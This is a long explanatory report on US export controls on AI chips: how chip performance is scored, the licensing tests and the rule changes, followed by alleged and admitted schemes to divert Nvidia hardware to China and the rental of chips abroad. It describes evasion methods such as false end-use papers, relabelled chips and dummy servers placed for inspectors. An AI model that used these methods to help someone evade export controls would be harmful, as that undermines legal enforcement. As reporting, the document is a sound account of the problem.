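# US export controls on AI chips, China's routes around them through third countries, and the effects on civilian AI development

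## What do the controls restrict, and how is a chip measured?

The United States restricts exports of its most capable AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, introduced the restrictions in October 2022 and has rewritten them several times since, most recently in November 2026. Before sending a controlled chip to China, a company needs a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular export, re-export or transfer. For most of the time since October 2022, BIS's default was to refuse licence applications. Chinese buyers have still obtained computing power through third countries. Some had chips shipped on from places where the sale was legal, and others rented time on chips that stayed abroad.

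Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of these chips, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them in Taiwan, and other firms build them into servers for data centres around the world. Hospitals, universities and online shops can use the same chips as weapons laboratories, so a control that BIS justifies on military grounds also affects civilian work in China and elsewhere.

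### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and instructions for combining them with an input. Nearly all of the computation consists of repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. An AI chip contains thousands of circuits that do this in parallel. Beside them are stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), that hold the parameters.

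Training means building a model from data. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter for every word-piece of training text, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion word-pieces of text needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts commonly use as a unit of computing power, has a rated speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At that speed, one H100 would need about 200 years to train the model, and a thousand would need about 74 days. In practice, training takes much longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

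Inference means running the finished model for users. A single request needs little arithmetic, but a language model writes its answer piece by piece, and for each piece the chip has to fetch from memory all the parameters the model uses. Operators reduce this burden by serving many users at once, so that they share each fetch. Even so, memory speed often limits inference, whereas training depends much more on arithmetic speed. The main US thresholds are based only on arithmetic performance.

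### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS's measure of a chip's computing power is total processing performance (TPP). The definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule of October 2023:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Bit length is the number of bits in the longest input to the multiplication. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Datasheet speeds normally include this doubling already, so in practice the score is the advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together.

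The formula includes bit length because the same circuits can typically do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. Without this correction, a chip's score would depend on which format its maker chose to advertise. In BIS's example, a chip could reach the 4,800 threshold with either 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Where the formats give different scores, the highest counts. Makers often advertise a chip's speed on "sparse" matrices, where it skips zeros. This can be double the ordinary speed, which is the one used to calculate TPP.

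The H100's TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. The H200 has more and faster memory but the same arithmetic speed, so its TPP is the same. The November 2026 rule limits certain rented computing to 12 million TPP, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's conversion of that limit to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. As a rough outside check, that works out to 16,000 TPP per chip, about 1% above the datasheet result.

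A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get round. A designer could split the H100's circuitry into four chips, each scoring about 3,950, which is under the 4,800 line, and a buyer could order four times as many. BIS said it added a second measure, performance density, in 2023 to prevent this workaround. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors. An H100 has 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4. Splitting it into four would leave the density unchanged, because each chip would have a quarter of the TPP and a quarter of the area.

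The October 2023 rule combines the two measures into an upper and a lower tier:

- **Upper tier:** a TPP of 4,800 or more; or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- **Lower tier:** a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The quarter-chips fall in the upper tier because of their density. One way to escape the controls is to cut the H100 into ten pieces, each below 1,600 TPP, but the designer would then have to make the ten pieces work together as well as one chip. The other is to lower the density by spreading the arithmetic over more silicon. A 4,000-TPP chip drops out of the lower tier if its density is under 1.6, but that takes more than 2,500 square millimetres of silicon, three times the area of an H100.

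The controls exempt chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming graphics cards, if they are under 4,800 TPP. The 2023 rule also let exporters send lower-tier data-centre chips, and gaming-type chips above 4,800 TPP, to China without a full licence if they first notified BIS and it didn't object within 25 days.

The table applies the thresholds to three Nvidia chips. The H100 and H200 figures are based on Nvidia's specifications, and the H20 figures come from trade press reports. The H20's density figure assumes that its die is the same size as the H100's.

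| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Performance density | Memory | Under the October 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 80 GB at 3.35 TB a second | Upper tier, at over three times the 4,800 line |
| H200 | 990 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 141 GB at 4.8 TB a second | Upper tier |
| H20 | 148 | about 2,370 | 2.9 | 96 GB at 4.0 TB a second | Outside both tiers |

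Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its TPP is about 30 points below the 2,400 threshold of the first lower-tier test, and its density of 2.9 is just below the 3.2 threshold of the second. Nvidia had also adapted to the October 2022 rule, which counted the speed of a chip's links to other chips as well as its arithmetic, by selling Chinese customers versions with slower links. BIS concluded that these chips were nearly as good for training, and in 2023 it dropped link speed from the test.

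The H20 is much slower than the H100 at arithmetic, but its memory is faster. In the training example above, a thousand H20s would need about sixteen months at full rated speed, compared with 74 days for a thousand H100s. For inference, suppose the same 70-billion-parameter model is stored at 8 bits per parameter, so that it fills 70 GB. If the chip must read all of it for each word-piece, memory speed limits the output for a single user to about 48 word-pieces a second on an H100, 57 on an H20 and 69 on an H200. The uncontrolled H20 therefore outperforms the H100 on this task with 15% of its TPP. Serving many users together makes arithmetic speed matter more and shrinks the H20's advantage, but TPP is still a better guide to training than to inference. The US government also came to treat the H20 as a problem, and in April 2025 it told Nvidia that sales to China would need a licence.

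### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

US export law covers an H100 even if it goes from a factory in Taiwan to a server builder in another Asian country and then to a data centre in a third, without entering the United States. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, BIS claims authority over an item if it is of US origin, is shipped from the United States, is foreign-made with more than a set share of US content (generally 25%), or is foreign-made and the "direct product" of certain US technology or production equipment.

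That last ground is the foreign direct product rule, which can apply even to goods with no American parts. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* legally defines a direct product as the immediate product of using a technology or a piece of software. The rule also covers goods made in a factory that is itself such a product, or whose essential equipment is. Advanced chip factories depend on American design software and machines, so in practice the rule could cover nearly every leading AI chip.

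BIS may require a licence for a chip under its authority, and whether it does depends on where the chip is going and who it is for. In 2023 BIS applied the chip version of the rule to goods bound for a list of countries of concern, and to goods bound anywhere in the world if a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country took part in the deal, even as a middleman. The rule now applies to goods bound for any country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept that worldwide scope in November 2026 when it scrapped most of the rest of the January 2025 rule.

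A contract manufacturer such as TSMC may not know whether a chip it makes is restricted, because it works from a customer's design and TPP depends on how the finished chip performs. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised factories filling orders from China and the other countries on its lists to treat more than 50 billion transistors together with high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign, and to find out more before shipping. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories and packaging firms to presume that certain advanced logic chips belong in the upper tier and are for data centres, unless BIS approves the designer or the facts meet set conditions. BIS narrowed those conditions in November 2026. A chip from an unapproved designer can therefore need a licence before anyone has worked out its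 TPP.

### The destination test and the headquarters test

The destination test depends on the country the chip is going to. In October 2022 the list was China and Macau. A year later BIS extended it to three of its existing country groups: D:1 (national-security concerns), D:4 (missile proliferation) and D:5 (US arms embargoes), except for close partners that appear on separate lists. D:5 has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) names Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt among the countries added in 2023.

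How strict a licence requirement is depends on the destination. For most of the countries added in 2023, BIS presumed it would approve applications and mainly wanted to see where the chips went. For China, Macau and the rest of the arms-embargoed group, it presumed it would refuse them.

The headquarters test applies if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips are going. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added it in 2023 after reports that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centres abroad. The test depends on what the exporter knows at the time of sale. In the same rule, BIS asked companies how to define a headquarters and whether they could get the information to identify one, so it was aware that ownership might be hard to trace.

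Under the 2023 rule, whether a buyer of H100s needs a licence depends on where the buyer is and where its parent company is headquartered. A children's hospital in Shanghai needs a licence, and BIS presumes it will refuse. The same applies to an American car maker's office in Shanghai, because the destination test ignores the owner's nationality. A Chinese car maker's subsidiary in Munich needs a licence under the headquarters test, even if the chips stay in Germany and are used only to train a parking assistant. A bank in Hanoi needs a licence because of its location but can expect to get it. A German university in Munich doesn't need one.

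Both tests apply even if the use is civilian. BIS has separate rules that add restrictions on military users, but a buyer can't avoid the chip controls by showing that its purpose is peaceful. The closest thing to a civilian exemption is a recent, narrow exception in the November 2026 restrictions on rented computing, which don't cover "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for shoppers or posts for social-media users.

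Until that month, companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil could generally buy the chips without a licence, provided they had no Chinese parent company. BIS has now added the five countries to the destination test, with an exception for US-headquartered buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals in which every party has prior approval. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Secretary of Commerce can designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

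Both tests originally applied to the delivery of chips. Whether a Chinese company could rent the same chips from someone else's data centre was "less settled" until the new rule restricted such rentals, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### The purpose that BIS states

In the 2023 rule, BIS argued that advanced chips are used to train advanced models, which can improve the design of weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, speed up military planning and logistics, and support surveillance. It listed battlefield uses including unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition, cyber attacks and guidance for hypersonic missiles. BIS also wrote that China's government wants the chips to overtake the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

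BIS makes so little allowance for civilian buyers partly because of China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the state encourages companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology. BIS cited support for this policy when it added Chinese firms to its Entity List in December 2024 (the list names companies and bodies that nobody may supply with controlled items without a licence). If a civilian laboratory can be called on to help the army, its promise of civilian use at the time of sale gives little assurance. The laboratory could also hand over a trained model more easily than a rack of servers, and export inspectors would not see the transfer.

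The argument has a gap, because a policy of sharing doesn't show how often a given kind of civilian work ends up in military hands. The answer is surely different for a weather model and for image recognition, but the two tests treat all of a country's buyers as one risk. This approach is easy to administer, but it burdens civilian users the most.

The effect on civilians may also be intended. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in 2023 that it had tried not to interfere unduly with commercial trade, and in its press statement on the latest rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it promises to promote American technology for "legitimate commercial purposes". ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI.) Lawyers who advise the industry read the aim more broadly. The Mondaq article of 2023 took BIS's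 primary concern to be continued US leadership in AI, and Morrison Foerster describe an effort to limit the computing that Chinese companies can get for frontier models "for military and civilian purposes". If the aim is purely military, slowing civilian projects is a harm that BIS should want to reduce, but if it is to stay ahead in AI generally, slower civilian progress in China is part of the policy's purpose.

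### The rules by date

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for AI chip exports worldwide and capped exports to most countries. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind it until November 2026. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* links the eighteen-month gap between the announcement and the rescission to the growth of data centres in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power.

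The other reversal came in December 2025, when President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 directly to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implemented the decision the next month in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a licence, but BIS reviews applications for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips case by case instead of presuming refusal.

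| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences to send advanced AI chips, and certain tools for making chips, to China and Macau. |
| October 2023 | BIS adopts TPP and performance density, adds more countries and introduces the headquarters test. |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools to the controls. |
| January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule and, separately, stricter checks for chip factories. |
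| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| December 2025 | President Trump decides to allow licensed sales of the H200 to China. |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts rented computing, adds five countries to the destination test and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. |

The November 2026 interim final rule has been in force since 19 November, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the text.

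## How are chips shipped to China through third countries?

Diversion means sending a controlled item to a buyer or country for which BIS has not authorised it. It often starts with a purchase in a country such as Malaysia or Singapore, where most buyers needed no licence until November 2026. The buyer gives the seller an end-use statement, a written account of who will use the chips and where, and then sends the chips to China. An honest cloud company would place the same order with the same paperwork, so the seller has to look beyond the documents to detect diversion.

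The most detailed public account of the route comes from a criminal case in New York. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors accuse three men of conspiring to divert an American manufacturer's servers, with Nvidia chips inside, to China. They say a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of these servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. The March 2026 indictment calls the buyer "Company-1" and does not name the manufacturer. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

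The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. The most senior defendant, Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges. Much of what follows is therefore the prosecutors' account, which no jury has tested.

### From order to arrival

Nvidia's chips usually pass through at least one other company before reaching the one that runs them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has explained that Nvidia sells to computer makers, which add other companies' parts and sell the machines to data centres or cloud providers, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. The server maker is therefore better placed than Nvidia to ask who the customer is.

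Prosecutors in the New York case say the server maker's own people arranged the orders. Liaw sat on the board and ran business development, and Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office. The two allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told Company-1's executives what to order. The defendants and those executives then allegedly prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user.

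As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits, according to Nonpro Archive's report on the indictment. Prosecutors say the defendants helped produce false leases to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with Liaw to get the holds lifted. If this is right, compliance staff saw the warning signs but were overruled.

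The servers took an indirect route, but one that was ordinary for the industry. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and they then went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Company-1 used a logistics firm to repack them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The repacking gave the logistics firm a reason to ask questions, since a data-centre operator has little need to hide what its boxes contain. Customs officers along the route had fewer signs that something was wrong.

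Diverted chips can also be removed from their servers before being shipped. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used thousands of chips from servers dismantled abroad. The report remains unproven, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment at the time.

Banks could also see the payments in the New York scheme, because the money for the servers passed through financial institutions in that city. A payment from a Southeast Asian company to an American manufacturer would not look odd by itself. Where the money came from before that can be more revealing, as in a separate case in Texas, where more than $50 million arrived by wire transfer from China.

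Prosecutors say that after the real servers had gone, the defendants set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, where Company-1 was supposedly storing the real ones. Super Micro's auditors saw some of the dummies at a rented warehouse in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and a broker allegedly reused some of them, using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras in the warehouse filmed them. Inspectors could have exposed the replicas by switching on a few machines, but not by counting boxes and reading labels.

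The Justice Department does not say that all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers Company-1 bought went to China. It does say that servers worth at least $510 million were diverted there between late April and mid-May 2025, about seven months before the Commerce Department's inspection.

### What the other cases show, and how far each is proven

In the Texas case, third countries served partly as a cover story. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others used false shipping papers and exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips to China, Hong Kong and other destinations.

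The case is best known for the relabelling of chips, which is alleged in a separate, unproven complaint against Fanyue Gong, the owner of a technology company in New York. Prosecutors allege that his associates bought chips through intermediaries, who said the customers were in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then, they say, replaced Nvidia's labels with the name of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. Federal officers detained some of the equipment, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese IT company, allegedly discussed what story would get it released. The Wire China reports that Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty, and that the Justice Department announced the case on the day the government decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200. Many of the smuggled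 chips were H200s.

Singapore's largest known case concerns Aperia International, which sold 917 servers to two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Prosecutors say the servers contained restricted Nvidia hardware. In July 2026 they charged Aperia and three other firms with making false claims when buying servers. In November they brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, an executive of both Superphi and NJ Global Financial, alleging that these companies had reason to believe the servers were linked to a crime by Aperia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Investigators have not established that the servers reached China.

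A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H100, was found in a Shanghai data centre. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* reports that Gigabyte Technology, the Taiwanese firm that built the rack, traced its serial numbers to a Malaysian customer. The customer had received the rack as a sample in late 2025, and smaller deliveries followed. How the rack reached Shanghai is unknown. Gigabyte says it held the necessary permits and had a signed agreement against resale to restricted destinations. It has asked the customer for an explanation and says it will stop supplying the customer if it confirms a breach.

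Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud company, is the largest of the cases by value and the least settled. It imported about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* reports that the US Commerce and Justice Departments are running a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed routed chips to Chinese companies, while Singapore is looking into false declarations about server purchases. The import total doesn't show how much of the hardware, if any, went to China, because Megaspeed also rented out chips in data centres abroad. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to count its chips and assess its compliance. The US government has since put several Megaspeed affiliates on the Entity List, which doesn't require a criminal conviction.

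Financing documents connect the Shanghai rack to a facility associated with a former Megaspeed executive. This connection is a reason to investigate Megaspeed further, but it doesn't show that the company bought or shipped the rack.

| Case | Guilty pleas | Charged, with no verdict reported | Did the hardware reach China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | Ting-Wei Sun | Yih-Shyan Liaw, who denies the charges, and Ruei-Tsang Chang | Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth did |
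| Texas ring | Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global | Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who pleaded not guilty | Yes, though the $160 million includes attempted exports |
| Aperia | None | Five people and six companies | Not established |
| Gigabyte rack | None | None reported | Yes, in Shanghai |
| Megaspeed | None | None reported | Under investigation |

Sun's plea makes the New York case much stronger than it was in March. He admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, which is hard to explain if no diversion took place. But his plea does not establish what Liaw knew, and Constantin (2026) reports Liaw's denial in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Chang has yet to appear in court, according to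 UDN's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*. The court plans to sentence Sun in September 2027. Super Micro said in August 2026 that an independent investigation had found its current senior managers unaware of the scheme.

### Nvidia's denials and Huang's testimony

The rack in Shanghai is a Grace Blackwell system. For years Nvidia played down the diversion of AI chips, and in May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of any. He said a Grace Blackwell system would not fit in anyone's backpack and weighs nearly two tons.

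On 3 December 2026, however, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a supply chain too complicated to follow, in which the smuggling happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

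That explanation fits the New York case, where a server maker and a false end user stood between Nvidia and the buyers in China. It fits Megaspeed much less well, because Megaspeed was Nvidia's customer and cloud partner. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating.

The record shows that Huang was publicly dismissing the problem when he knew that US officials were investigating one of Nvidia's customers. The Commerce Department opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. Huang attributed that decision to blocked inspections of shipments. He told senators that he had learned of the investigation in 2024 and first suspected diversion "around 2025", the year of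 his denial in Taipei. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of lying repeatedly to justify sales to China, in the opening statement that Hendrix (2026) reproduces in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. The record doesn't prove her accusation, because Huang could have known about the investigation without having evidence of a crime.

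Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would hire three compliance and security officers reporting to Huang and require a location-tracking tool in some data centres outside the United States. It also said it would keep checking shipments at customers' sites.

### What C4ADS found in public records

Criminal cases show only the schemes that investigators have uncovered. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade through public records, instead looked for chips in documents that buyers and shippers had filed themselves. Its September 2026 study combined Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government records and company registers (C4ADS, 2026).

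The trade data contained records of 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. In earlier work with the *New York Times*, C4ADS had used such data to find a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted chips. The company had also exported similar hardware. This kind of search relies on accurate customs descriptions, so it would miss a shipment labelled "computer parts".

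C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) examines procurement contracts inside China dated from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each. The chips were often part of large orders covering many products, and regional resellers with no established authorisation from Nvidia handled many of the sales. In one contract, a state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s, the H100's predecessor, from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

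Several of the stated purposes are civilian. Peking University's health science centre wanted equipment for a hospital's AI platform, and Shanghai Maritime University wanted chips to control a container terminal remotely. C4ADS stresses the buyers' connections. For example, the maritime university has supplied a ship-design institute that belongs to a state-owned defence manufacturer. This link shows who might benefit from the university's research, but it is little evidence of what the chips in the container terminal do.

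The documents are also better evidence that restricted chips are on sale in China than of how they got there. An A100 could have entered the country before the licence requirement began in October 2022. The maritime university's request includes two A800s, a version of the A100 with slower links that Nvidia sold legally in China until the 2023 rule. The university had also not yet awarded the contract.

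C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the true volume, since it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. The understatement may be large. In the New York case, the $510 million that prosecutors say went to China in about three weeks is 38 times the value of the 50 shipments C4ADS found over three years. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts total smuggling through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The 50 shipments are useful because they reveal the routes and because similar shipments recur year after year.

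### Why BIS detects so little

BIS has few people in the places where diversion happens. In 2023 it had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. An officer who visits a warehouse sees only what is there that day, and the owner may have moved the chips beforehand or may move them afterwards. A check on one buyer also doesn't cover whoever buys the chips from it next.

BIS also depends on companies to report what they have sold and to whom. Its rules require exporters to trace end users, and its guidance lists warning signs for resellers, but C4ADS found gaps in enforcement. Each extra reseller may know only its immediate customer. Once a chip is in China, further sales are between firms that American officials can't readily inspect.

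Enforcement can be slow even after a company comes under suspicion. The Megaspeed investigation began in 2024, but the US government blacklisted the affiliates only in November 2026, after the $4.6 billion worth of imports had taken place. BIS inspected Megaspeed, and the company says it cooperated, but neither has published the findings.

### Singapore's law on re-export

Under American law, US export rules apply to chips in Singapore, but Singapore's police and customs officers enforce Singapore's laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026, "We do not enforce America's export controls." He added that the government did not want companies to use Singapore to get around them.

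The Aperia charges show what Singapore can do within that position. Its prosecutors have relied on offences of fraud and dealing in the proceeds of crime, which depend on whether someone lied to a supplier and whether later buyers had reason to know of the lie. This gives the end-use statement some force in local law. Prosecutors also need the supplier's records, because they have to prove what the buyer said and that it was false.

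Goods may also never enter the country where the paperwork is. Wong said the chips Megaspeed bought from Nvidia did not enter Singapore, so its customs officers could not inspect them. Singapore and the United States jointly inspected the company's premises in 2025, but Singapore found too little evidence to charge the executive it questioned. It later said it had "received limited information or assistance" from the American side, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

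### Malaysia's law on re-export

Malaysia has required a permit for all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips since 14 July 2025, according to the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI)'s *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025). The rule covers chips that a company imports into Malaysia and then sends to China, because sending them on is an export from Malaysia. The Straits Times also reported the permit requirement, but The Rakyat Post wrote that the government had admitted to lacking specific laws against re-export.

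However, the rule is weaker than the announcement suggests. MITI based it on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" provision for goods that are not on Malaysia's control list. Under that section, an exporter must notify the authorities 30 days ahead if it knows of or has reasonable grounds to suspect misuse, which Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* identifies as a connection with the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction.

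Under MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller*, the exporter submits a form and officials decide whether it needs a permit. The law firm Rahmat Lim advises in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* that the form is necessary only if the shipment may involve a "restricted activity" under the Act. An exporter that claimed to be supplying a shopping website in Shenzhen could therefore argue that it had nothing to report. MITI's statement suggests that such an exporter would have to submit the form, since it refers to all exports and says the aim is to stop companies from evading American controls through Malaysia.

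Gigabyte delivered the Blackwell rack in late 2025, so Malaysia's permit system was in place when the rack left for Shanghai. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, has said that the country did not approve the shipments now in question, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The $510 million worth of servers in the New York case moved before July 2025, so they would not have needed this permit even if Company-1 was in Malaysia, which prosecutors have not said.

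An export permit is also hard to enforce if nobody records imports. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked Washington for a list of the buyers.

Malaysian ministers have given different impressions of how many chips have left the country. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in November that there was no sign that Megaspeed's chips had left. Johari, speaking about the industry generally, said that some companies had rented data-centre space, imported chips and re-exported them without using them in Malaysia, according to *Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law*. On 19 November a deputy minister told Parliament that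 the government would review past shipments with customs' help, Alhadjri and Zain (2026) report in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*.

Johari's ministry is drafting a law that would make data-centre operators disclose their identities, site locations, electricity use and the number of AI chips they have imported. The electricity figure could be the most useful, because chips shipped on to China use no electricity in Malaysia.

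## How do Chinese companies use chips that stay abroad?

A Chinese company can rent time on chips in a data centre outside China, in Malaysia for example, send its training data there and take the finished model home. Until November 2026 US rules mostly allowed this, though the company would have needed a licence to buy the same chips. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access would account for about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of the year, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, relaying a report by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

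### Renting, leasing and flying in the data

In the simplest arrangement, a Chinese company rents chips from a foreign cloud provider by the hour or month. The provider owns the servers, the company sends its work over the internet, and other customers use the rest of the machines.

A company that needs thousands of chips for months is more likely to lease a large part of a data centre. A "colocation" operator may supply the space, power and cooling, while a second company installs and runs the servers, which the tenant uses remotely.

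The New York Times reported an arrangement like this in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, where Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) adds that an Alibaba subsidiary provided financing to Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its IT equipment as collateral. If both accounts are right, the arrangement was closer to ownership than an ordinary rental is, because Alibaba had the use of the chips and its subsidiary had a claim on Speedmatrix's equipment in case of default.

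YTL's power company has called reports that its data centres helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue", and says it supplied space, power, cooling and connectivity. This denies that chips were physically transferred, but Alibaba could have used them remotely, so the denial doesn't settle the Times's claim.

Alibaba's cloud business also has six data centres of its own in Malaysia, and TikTok's parent company uses capacity in Johor, UA.News reports. The Malaysian government has no count of how much of Johor's capacity Chinese tenants use, so the figures come from outside estimates. Operators had not given the trade ministry details about their customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). An analyst at the Malaysian bank MBSB told the newspaper that operators had never had to disclose this and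 that confidentiality agreements bind most of them.

The White House has claimed that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, used Nvidia chips in Thailand. The White House is a party to the dispute, and even if the claim is true, Moonshot did not necessarily break the export controls, since Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips in Thailand for most of this period.

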